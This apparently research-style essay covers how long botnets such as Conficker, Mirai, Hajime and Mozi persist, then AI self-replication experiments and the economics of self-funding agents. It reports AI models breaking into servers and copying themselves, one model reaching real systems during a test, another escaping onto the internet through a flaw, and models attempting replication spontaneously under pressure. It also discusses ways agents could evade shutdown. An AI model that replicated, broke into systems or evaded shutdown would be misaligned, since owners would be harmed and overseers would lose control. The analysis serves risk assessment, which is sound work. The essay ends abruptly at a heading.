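The size of a botnet that lasts months or years is hard to measure, because researchers usually see infected machines' internet addresses, which providers keep reassigning. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) note in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, a study of Conficker, that a German subscriber's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same one for months. Over a month, one infected computer in Germany could therefore look like thirty computers.

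The table compares the addresses that researchers recorded over long periods with estimates of how many machines were infected at once.

| Botnet | Addresses recorded | Machines infected at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 223 million in 2009 | More than 6 million in spring 2010 |
| Mirai | 55.4 million in seven months | 600,000 at the peak |
| Hajime | 5.4 million in four months | 95,746 at the peak |

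Mirai's address count is more than 90 times its peak size, so reporting it as the number of infected devices would greatly exaggerate how large the botnet was.

Counting addresses can also understate the number of infected machines, because some providers put many customers behind a single address. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis for this reason. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found about 3.6 infected devices per address in China during two stable periods, but more addresses than devices in Brazil.

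Counting over short periods avoids most of the inflation. Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows fair comparisons over time. Herwig and colleagues could count more accurately because each copy of Hajime generates its own encryption key. Over long periods, even counting keys gives too high a total, because a reinfected device gets a new key. The 10.5 million keys that Herwig's team collected in four months therefore represent a smaller number of devices.

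### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January about a third of machines still didn't have the patch. The worm also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords on shared folders.

Computers infected with Conficker looked for instructions at a list of web domains that changed daily. Security companies and domain registries worked out the list and took over the domains first, so the worm's creators lost control of most of the botnet within months. The infected computers kept contacting the domains, and the defenders' servers logged the connections. Asghari and colleagues used those logs, from February 2009 to September 2014, to compare 62 countries.

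Conficker kept spreading after it lost its controllers. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reports well over 6 million infected systems in the spring of 2010. That was a huge botnet, but less than 1% of the roughly one billion personal computers in use. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after all the relevant patches were available. Asghari and colleagues found no arrest or new patch that could explain the timing, and concluded that Conficker had probably run out of unprotected machines.

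After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, with rates ranging from about 23% in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand.

Conficker was not self-sustaining during this decline, because new infections no longer made up for the losses. It lasted because the losses were slow. A program can therefore survive for many years with a reproduction number below one, as long as few people remove it.

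Conficker declined no faster in countries with national clean-up campaigns than elsewhere (p = 0.54), although Asghari and colleagues had expected the campaigns to help. These countries, which included Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up centres that worked with internet providers to warn customers and help them remove infections. Providers may have seen little reason to spend money on removing a botnet that nobody controlled. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

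Conficker also blocked Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which might otherwise have removed it automatically. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, so its victims seem to have been less likely than the average user to replace or upgrade their computers.

The neglect was risky even though Conficker had become mostly harmless. About 15% of the addresses in GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. Shared and reassigned addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

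Countries differed much more in how many machines Conficker infected than in how quickly it declined. Software piracy and the general development of computing and communications together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after Asghari and colleagues allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. With development held equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies often turned off updates for fear that Microsoft would disable their software. The researchers therefore recommended installing security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

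Finland may be an exception to the poor record of organised clean-up. Since 2005 it had run a system for notifying infected users, and its infection rates stayed low for years. We can't prove from one wealthy country that the system was responsible, but a scheme already running when the worm arrived had a better chance of helping than one started after the peak.

### Mirai and its rivals

By 2016 many households had internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers with almost none of the protection that personal computers had gained. Mirai spread among these devices by trying common default passwords. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours.

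In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the botnet by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody had a good reason to contact those addresses, and Mirai's attempts to do so had a distinctive pattern. In September 2016 the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, after some operators added a new way to infect home routers, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

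Patching seems to have ended the November surge. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers' routers were among the targets, updated them remotely soon after the attack. Elsewhere, infections fell most in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5% of its infected devices between September and February, which suggests that the company intervened. Ten networks had accounted for 44% of all infections in September, so a few companies could greatly reduce the total.

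Mirai also depended on owners leaving their devices on. Restarting a device removed the infection, although the device could catch it again if the password stayed the same.

In late September 2016, Mirai's source code appeared on a public forum, and other people began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. When versions of Mirai took over a device, they shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. Operators also attacked one another directly. Of 484 addresses used for control servers, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

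This is a small test of the idea that competition between replicators produces ever more capable ones. The new way into routers briefly doubled the number of infected devices. But one of the fastest-changing versions ranked only 19th of 33 by the researchers' rough measure of size, while the version that ranked first showed no sign of having changed. By February there were dozens of variants but fewer infected devices. The operators mostly fought over the same devices, and taking a camera from a rival didn't increase the total.

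Over a longer period, people added to the supply of vulnerable devices. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that Mirai's methods still worked largely unchanged on the same kinds of device nearly ten years later. The number of devices open to attack had grown, but the attacks had not become more sophisticated. According to ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026), the number of botnet control servers worldwide rose by 24% in the second half of 2025, to more than 21,000.

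### Hajime and the need for a programmer

Hajime appeared at about the same time as Mirai and infected many of the same devices, but it had not launched any attacks by the time Herwig and colleagues published their study in 2019. It copied and updated itself, and closed some of the routes that other malware used. Some researchers suspected that its author was trying to protect the devices.

It is also a peer-to-peer botnet, so infected devices pass updates to one another and defenders have no central server to seize. The peer-to-peer design let Herwig and colleagues query the network every 16 minutes for four months in 2018.

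Until late March, Hajime held steady at about 40,000 devices, though the median infection lasted only about five hours. Every 20 minutes, some 2,000 copies disappeared and about as many appeared, enough to replace the whole population roughly every seven hours. Herwig and colleagues suspected that owners were restarting devices that Hajime then infected again, but they could not confirm this from outside.

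Hajime was therefore self-sustaining, with a reproduction number close to one, in a way that Conficker, in its decline, was not.

The botnet grew only when its operator gave it new ways to infect devices. On 24 March the operator added one aimed at a common brand of router, and the average number of active copies rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next hour. It passed 93,000 a day later. In May the operator added another method, based on flaws that others had made public ten days earlier, and the botnet reached its maximum of 95,746 active copies within 31 hours. By the end of the month, it was back to about 42,000.

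Hajime's operator released no updates between the end of October and mid-March, and the botnet did not grow during the part of that period that Herwig and colleagues measured. Hajime could copy itself tens of thousands of times a day, but it could not discover new kinds of devices to infect. Experiments with AI-driven worms test whether software can now find new kinds of targets itself.

### Mozi after the arrests

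Mozi, another peer-to-peer botnet of routers and video recorders, borrowed code from Mirai and other malware. The Hacker News (2021) reports that it grew from 323 nodes in December 2019 to 15,800 in April 2020, doubling about every three weeks, and later reached 1.5 million. If the last figure is a running total of addresses, far fewer devices were infected at any one time.

Mozi accounted for 90% of global botnet traffic between late 2019 and mid-2020, according to IBM security researchers cited in Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*. Although it was abundant among botnets, other people's internet access did not depend on it, and the owners of infected routers could still turn them off.

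Chinese police took the creators of the Mozi botnet into custody in 2021. 360 Netlab, the security laboratory that had first described the botnet and had helped the police, expected it to shrink gradually but perhaps survive for a long time, The Record reported. The laboratory's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* explained that the remaining devices would go on infecting others without the creators' involvement. In 2023 the security company ESET was still tracking more than 200,000 different infected devices.

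Mozi's activity dropped suddenly that August, in India on the 8th and in China on the 16th. On its research site, WeLiveSecurity, ESET traced the drop to an update that shut down the original program, replaced it and closed off several ways into the device. The update was signed with the private keys of Mozi's authors, so ESET suspected that it came from either the authors themselves or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

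Whoever held the keys to Mozi's update system could send commands to every device that was listening. Without those keys, defenders would have had to clean or replace the devices one by one, because Mozi had no central server to seize.

The kill switch didn't remove Mozi completely. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (2026) found in *MoZombie* that devices were still communicating, scanning for targets and spreading the malware more than two years later. Some devices must have missed the update or later been reinfected with the old version. Mozi is probably the best example of a program that kept infecting new machines for years without anyone controlling it, but in that time it shrank from the world's most active botnet to a remnant that interests mainly researchers.

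### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The largest device botnets of 2025 and 2026 had active operators. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats Aisuru and Kimwolf as two programs run by the same people. Aisuru began infecting routers, cameras and similar devices in August 2024. About a year later the operators moved on to cheap Android TV boxes, which often have very poor security.

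The move gave them access to many more machines. Public estimates put Aisuru at a few hundred thousand devices in 2025 and Kimwolf at around two million by early 2026, more than three times Mirai's peak. These estimates have the same problems as other botnet counts, but Kimwolf was clearly very large.

When defenders went after the operators' control servers in December 2025, the operators added a function to Kimwolf to cope with the loss of servers. Unit 42 found the new version in early February.

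Another takedown followed in March 2026. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control addresses were still active afterwards, but that the amount of reported infrastructure had more than doubled since before the takedown. The operators may have been rebuilding, or more researchers may have been looking for their servers. Neither number measures how many TV boxes were still infected, and seizing a control server doesn't fix the boxes. Their owners may never notice a problem, because an infected box can still play films.

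## AI agents that copy themselves: what the experiments show

Mirai, Hajime and Kimwolf all depended on people to write each new way of infecting devices. An AI agent might find new ways itself. Since 2024, several groups have tested how much of the work of spreading agents can do alone, and journalists tend to call every success "self-replication".

That word covers four abilities:

1. copying a model's files to another machine;
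2. starting a working copy there;
3. having that copy repeat the process on a further machine;
4. keeping the population going while people remove its members.

An agent with access to both machines can do the first with a single command. The fourth depends on the defenders as much as on the agent, and a population isn't self-sustaining without it.

### Tests on machines the agent already controlled

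In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the copy worked like the original, ran separately from it and kept running. A 70-billion-parameter model from Meta succeeded in half of its trials, and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in nine out of ten. In 2025 the team tested 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

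The Fudan agents started with access to the machine and their own files. They had to find those files, run commands and fix errors. The results are good evidence for the first two abilities, but they do not show how an agent would gain access to someone else's computer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, broke self-replication into parts in *RepliBench* (2025). Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters off a developer's servers, installing them elsewhere, and staying there for a long time. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating, although they succeeded at many parts and were improving quickly. For instance, they could rent cloud machines but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies.

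The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts works, so an agent that succeeds on only 7% of attempts can score above 50%. The institute also scored the steps separately, and the chance of failure grows when an agent has to complete them in sequence. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, all five work only about a third of the time.

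### Breaking in, then copying

Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the break-in and the copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They gave each agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable server and told it to break in and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent.

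The table shows how far the agents got, leaving out runs in which they refused the task. Qwen models are Alibaba's open-weight models, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Took full control | Copied the parameters | Got a copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
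| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Copying files and starting a working copy are different skills. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the parameters in 32 of its 37 runs but got a copy working in only 6. Most of these models had less trouble breaking into an easy target than with the steps that followed.

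Air and colleagues had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B because the Claude models have no access to their own parameters and so couldn't copy themselves. An agent that succeeds 81% of the time was therefore installing one that succeeds 19% of the time, and a population descended from it would soon consist almost entirely of the weaker model.

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Its success rate is 19% if those runs are excluded and 7% if they count as failures. Excluding them is reasonable for judging what a criminal could do, because rewording the request or retraining an open-weight model can remove the refusals. It is less reasonable for judging what a model might do unprompted.

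Air and colleagues tested the third ability in two ways. In the first, they saved the state of a server after a successful run, started the new copy and pointed it at another target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. At those rates, a line of copies with one attempt at each target would get through all three about once in 930 tries.

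In the second test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a machine in Canada and did not step in while it ran. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. The result shows that a copy can repeat the process, but one chain is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

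These experiments show that *q*, the chance of success in the growth equation, is above zero for some freely available models on easy targets. The first premise depends partly on this. Each target had a single simple flaw, no defences, and enough graphics processors (the chips that run most large models) to hold the copy. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

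### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model, small enough to run on one graphics processor, and had to find its own ways into machines. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each of the 15 runs started from a single machine and lasted seven days.

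On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies, for about five generations in a typical run and seven in the two longest.

More than half of the agent's attempts to take over a machine failed, usually because it wrote faulty code to carry out a sound plan. Failures did it little harm, because other copies could try the same machine again and nobody was looking for them. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a copy of itself 88% of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written after it kept making mistakes on its own.

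Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given published information about the flaws, the agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. This bears on the third premise, that growth continues until the population is very large. Unlike Conficker or Hajime, a worm like this one could use newly published flaws to extend its range on its own, as long as it could access the information and the flaws remained unpatched.

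Most of the copies had to send their queries to a model on another machine, because only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. In the main runs, the researchers' own pool of processors handled all those queries, so the worm never had to keep its own model running on captured hardware. Guan and colleagues tested that separately on machines with real graphics processors, where the worm set up both the model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

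The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, then more slowly as the remaining machines proved harder to infect. The network may have been too small for exponential growth to show, or the copies may have had too little computing power to share.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, adding roughly 3.3 machines a day. If it had kept adding machines at that pace while defenders cleaned half of the infected ones each day, it would have levelled off at six or seven machines. Nobody cleaned any machines in the experiment, so almost any success rate would have produced growth.

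Other conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. On their project page, Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and write that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm's reach. If the 33 machines had been split into three sealed groups of 11, the worm could never have controlled more than 11. On the other hand, the researchers chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, whereas an attacker presumably would.

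### Replication on household devices

Few internet-connected machines have the processors these experiments used. If models could run on cheaper hardware, a replicating population might have a much larger carrying capacity. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

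They first asked a model with 9 billion parameters to get another small model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, the types tested included a Jetson Nano (a small circuit board for robotics and hobby projects), a Mac and a computer with a high-end gaming graphics card. This result is evidence for the second ability on a wider range of machines. Such flexibility could matter a good deal, because ordinary malware often fails on devices its author didn't plan for.

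#### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman also bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter model, so they split the model across all of them. The model ran but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

At that speed, setting up one more copy would take 71 to 150 hours, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect that a population of such replicators might take days to double, compared with 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm.

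Even a very large number of these boxes would also have little computing power. Huxiu reports that two million of them, about as many devices as Kimwolf is thought to have infected, would match only 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, renting as much computing power as the whole botnet has would cost $100 to $160 an hour. The botnet would be much harder to switch off than rented processors, but its size alone would give it little advantage in computing power.

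#### The replication test

Zhou and Freeman tested the full process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, starting the program on one of them. Only one of the open-weight models they tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 is too large for the target devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the model ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, and models of that size could do individual steps but couldn't put them together. The test therefore shows that a capable model can spread a weaker one, though switching off the server would have stopped the spread.

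Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. It is based on a general index of AI capability, and two models with the same score on that index may not be equally good at replicating.

The experiments suggest that copies can become more capable when each generation leaves notes for the next. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation, while later generations with notes reached as much as 84%. The model itself hadn't changed, but its successors started with more knowledge, much as each human generation does. Notes about installing software are a narrow example, and gains of this kind end when the task is nearly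 solved, but Conficker had nothing comparable.

### Were the tests too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Zhou and Freeman had engineered their experiment to succeed. He pointed out that their testing software launched the agents, that they told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a similar complaint about Air and colleagues' work. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

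Zhou and Freeman describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also gave a 1-billion-parameter model, running on a cheap home computer, control of three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

They reply that the trend matters more than the present level. In Air and colleagues' test, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% for a May 2025 release to 81% for a February 2026 release. OpenAI's rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in seven months. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that we are quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

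The trend is real, so a failure rate measured a year ago is not reassuring. But the success rate can't rise above 100%, and going from 81% to 100% on these targets would increase the reproduction number by less than a quarter. Further growth would have to come from copying faster, succeeding on harder targets or losing fewer copies. The published trends provide little evidence about the last two. Ladish's conclusion also depends on the copies surviving on those thousands of computers, which no one has tested.

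Kurtzer's point that the researchers told the agents to spread is a weak objection when a worm is released deliberately, because a criminal would give the same instruction. It is a stronger objection to predictions that an agent will begin replicating by itself. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on those predictions. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines.

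### When models entered real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into real systems during security tests, which partly addresses the complaint about soft targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the machines online, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. In an earlier incident, an OpenAI model got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

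Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. To look for more, it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that search flagged. It found no others of similar or worse severity. The search covered Anthropic's own testing and training, so it isn't evidence of what people elsewhere are doing with open-weight models.

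None of these incidents is known to have produced a self-sustaining population. The published accounts describe models entering systems they should not have, but none describes a model leaving a working copy of itself that made others. The models were pursuing the goals of a security exercise, which did not include replication. The incidents are evidence that some real systems are as easy to enter as laboratory ones, but they do not give values for *κ*, the number of agents each success adds, or *μ*, the fraction lost.

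Defenders can use these models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, was involved in OpenAI's incident. According to ChinaTalk, it used GLM-5.2 to patch its security. The same model spread through all eight machines in Zhou and Freeman's test. A forecast that assumes attacking agents improve but defenders don't will therefore overestimate the agents' growth.

### How long would copies have to survive?

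None of the three 2026 studies had anyone trying to remove the copies, but their measurements can still show how long a copy would need to last. If an attempt at copying takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *q*, the average wait for a success is *t*/*q*. A copy that typically lasts less than that won't replace itself.

The table shows this calculation for three cases. It assumes that a suitable target is always available and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The 6% in the second row comes from runs in which the agents, rather than the researchers' software, launched the next copy.

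| Case | Time per attempt | Success rate | Average life needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B on a server | 30–60 minutes | 33% | 1.5–3 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, copies launching copies | 30–60 minutes | 6% | 8–16 hours |
| 26B model on 15 television boxes | 71–150 hours | 100% (assumed) | 3–6 days |

Air and colleagues point out that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. A copy that ran for ten days would last far longer than any of the limits in the table. But that median covers all kinds of intrusion, many of them by people trying to avoid detection. A program that transfers more than 100 gigabytes and then runs an expensive processor continuously may attract attention sooner, at least where such activity is unusual. In a company that trains AI models, it might look like ordinary work.

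Botnet infections vary even more in how long they last. Conficker stayed on some computers for years, while the median Hajime infection lasted about five hours. If television boxes dropped out at Hajime's rate, only about one in 19,000 would still be infected after a 71-hour set-up, and the model needs 15 at once. Hajime is probably too pessimistic a comparison, because restarting a device may have been enough to remove it, and a program that saved itself to permanent storage would last longer. The existing evidence is compatible with both rapid growth and immediate extinction.

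The assumption about targets matters just as much. In ten days, a copy could make at least 240 attempts, but only if it could find 240 vulnerable servers with suitable processors. If it found one a month and succeeded 33% of the time, each copy would produce an average of 0.11 new copies in the ten days before defenders removed it. The population would die out, even though every agent in it could do everything Air and colleagues demonstrated.

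Researchers could measure the loss rate without releasing a worm by repeating Guan and colleagues' experiment with a security team working on the isolated network. They could record how long each copy lasted and whether the worm retook machines faster than the team cleaned them. Developers now have less formal reason to run such tests. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays model releases.

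## AI agents that pay for their own computing

In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the computing power. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to pay for its own or take somebody else's. An agent is economically self-supporting if its income covers the cost of model use, storage and everything else it needs to keep running.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this as a break-even condition:

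E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

*E[R]* is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

An agent whose income only matches its costs on average will eventually run out of money, because income varies and a run of bad weeks will empty its account. It also has nothing to spend on copies of itself. Suppose instead that each agent makes a profit of $2 a day, and that a copy costs $60, including a small reserve to run on while it looks for work. If agents last 20 days on average before someone shuts them down, the average agent saves about $40 in its lifetime, which is less than the price of one copy, so the population dies out even though every agent makes a profit.

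### What a self-sovereign agent would need

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that keeps itself running without ongoing human involvement. They list four properties it would need.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | It works without real-time human oversight | Agents have run for days with nobody directing them |
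| Resource autonomy | It obtains and spends enough to do without a sponsor | Agents can hold and spend money, but have rarely earned much |
| Persistence | It moves or copies itself, so no single party can easily shut it down | Agents have copied themselves in tests where nobody removed the copies |
| Adaptive capability | It changes its methods when conditions change | Agents change tactics, but often break things when they modify themselves |

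A self-sovereign agent would earn its own income, pay for copies of itself on several companies' servers, and revise its own strategies and code. Most of the parts for such an agent exist. Anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it without proving who they are, and some model services and hosting companies accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but acknowledge the "current absence" of complete ones.

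Nobody has shown the three mechanisms working together, and income is the weakest of the three. A wallet lets an agent hold money but doesn't help it earn any. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive by being profitable at one narrow task, or only some of the time. That is true of a single agent with savings, but the income from a narrow task can support only a few copies of the agent.

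One prediction is that agents will become self-funding first, then spread copies across hosts, and finally adapt without help. Software doesn't have to follow that order. The Mozi botnet spread for years on other people's routers without paying for them.

The first agents that pay for their own computing may not be fully independent. Qu and colleagues think developers are more likely to start with agents that share their income, for instance through a common wallet. A developer who controls the wallet can stop the agents by withdrawing the money.

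### Three ways to get computing power

An agent could rent servers and run an open-weight model on them, use a model through a paid service, or take over other people's machines. (Buying hardware outright would require a person to house it and plug it in.)

| Method | Cost | Who is likely to notice | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting servers for its own model | $120–$192 a day for two H100 processors, at the prices Air and colleagues give | The hosting company, which sees payments and processor use | The hosting company or a payment company |
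| Paying for a model service | Varies with use; about $1 an hour for one cheap model | The model provider, which processes every request | The provider, the agent's host or a payment company |
| Taking over machines | No rent, but some copies are lost to clean-up | Owners and security teams, if they are looking | Owners, security teams or internet providers |

A paid service is usually the cheapest option for a single agent because thousands of customers share the same processors, but it also leaves the agent most exposed to losing access. Anthropic once suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models and later restored it. During the suspension, an agent that depended on either model would have had to switch to another or stop.

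An agent that steals computing power avoids paying for it, but how long each copy will run is usually less predictable. An owner might ignore an infected television box for years but notice a stolen cloud account when the first invoice arrives.

### Agents made of text files

The early 2026 post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that would copy themselves without copying a model. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, while a model with 500 billion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte, or 20 million times as much.

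Such an agent copies itself by opening an account on a server, downloading OpenClaw, uploading its text files and starting the program. The new copy sends its requests to the same paid model service as the original. Current models can do all of this, and some hosting companies offer small servers for free. The agent avoids the 100-gigabyte transfers and expensive processors that Air and colleagues' agents needed, but it has to keep paying for the model.

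Because copying costs so little, an agent could divide its savings among many copies. A commenter on the post compared one copy with enough money for 500 million tokens to a hundred copies with enough for 5 million each. If the single copy had a 60% chance of finding a steady income and each of the hundred had only a 2% chance, at least one of the hundred would succeed about 87% of the time. The advantage would mostly disappear if all hundred tried the same thing, because they would tend to fail together.

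The post names four ways to stop these agents:

- hosting companies can shut down their servers;
- model providers can refuse their requests;
- payment companies can block their funds;
- security researchers can exploit flaws in the software that runs them.

Its author didn't expect the first wave to do much harm. Only a few companies then offered models that could handle long tasks well, so those companies could stop the agents by refusing to serve them. The companies would first have to pick out the agents' requests from tens of trillions of tokens of daily traffic. A commenter also pointed out that agents able to switch to an open-weight model would no longer need those companies.

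Open-weight models have since improved enough to make that a serious problem. Another commenter had argued that an effective agent needed a model like Claude Opus 4.6, and that open models would take six to nine months to catch up. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The open-weight GLM-5.2 finishes with an average of $8,314 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,018, a difference well within the margin of error.

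Agents that use GLM-5.2 still need somebody's servers, because the model is far too large for household devices. Hosting companies could cut these agents off, but they would have to act together, and there are many more of them than leading model developers.

### How many copies could customers support?

An agent that can copy itself cheaply still has to find customers for each copy. The following numbers are made up to illustrate the limit. Suppose customers within the agents' reach spend $100,000 a day on work the agents can do, and each copy costs $20 a day to run. At most 5,000 copies can break even:

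$100,000 / $20 = 5,000

If rivals take 90% of the spending, $10,000 is left and only 500 copies can break even. This limit works like a carrying capacity in ecology. An extra copy doesn't bring in another $20, so the same $10,000 has to support more agents and the average agent loses money.

The population also has to replace its losses. If 5% of copies disappear each day and each replacement costs $100, replacement adds $5 a day to the cost of each copy. The limits then fall to 4,000 copies without rivals and 400 with rivals.

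Real running costs may be much higher than $20 a day. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on model use in 72 hours, or roughly $133 per agent per day. At that cost, the same market would support about 750 copies without rivals and 75 with them.

Agents can't raise the limit just by paying one another; they need money from outside the population. If one agent pays another $50 for advice, the population has no more money than before, and both agents have used computing power to make the deal.

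#### What would raise the limit

New kinds of work could bring in more money, as in the popular argument in which an agent moves from freelancing to selling its own software. If customers spend another $100,000 a day on the new work, the limit doubles. It rises by less if they move spending from the old service to the new one.

Lower computing costs can also raise the limit on copies, but they usually help rivals as well. If the cost of a copy falls from $20 to $10 and customers still spend $100,000, the limit rises from 5,000 to 10,000. But if competition also halves prices and customers buy the same amount of work, they spend only $50,000 and the limit stays at 5,000. Cheaper computing therefore supports more copies only if customers buy more when prices fall, or if the agents' costs fall faster than everyone else's.

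Agents could also invest some of their income to earn more later, but money spent on running copies isn't available for investment. Suppose rivals leave $10,000 a day of paid work, and 250 copies can do all of it. Running them costs $5,000 a day, so they have $5,000 left to invest. Running 500 copies would use up the full $10,000. At Air and colleagues' prices, the 250 copies could rent between 52 and 83 H100 processors with their surplus. That is enough to adapt an existing model, but leading AI companies use tens of thousands of processors to train new ones.

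Cheaper investments may earn back their cost sooner. For example, agents could leave notes about customers or suppliers for their copies, like the set-up notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. These notes would cost almost nothing and could raise the copies' income.

### Can agents earn enough?

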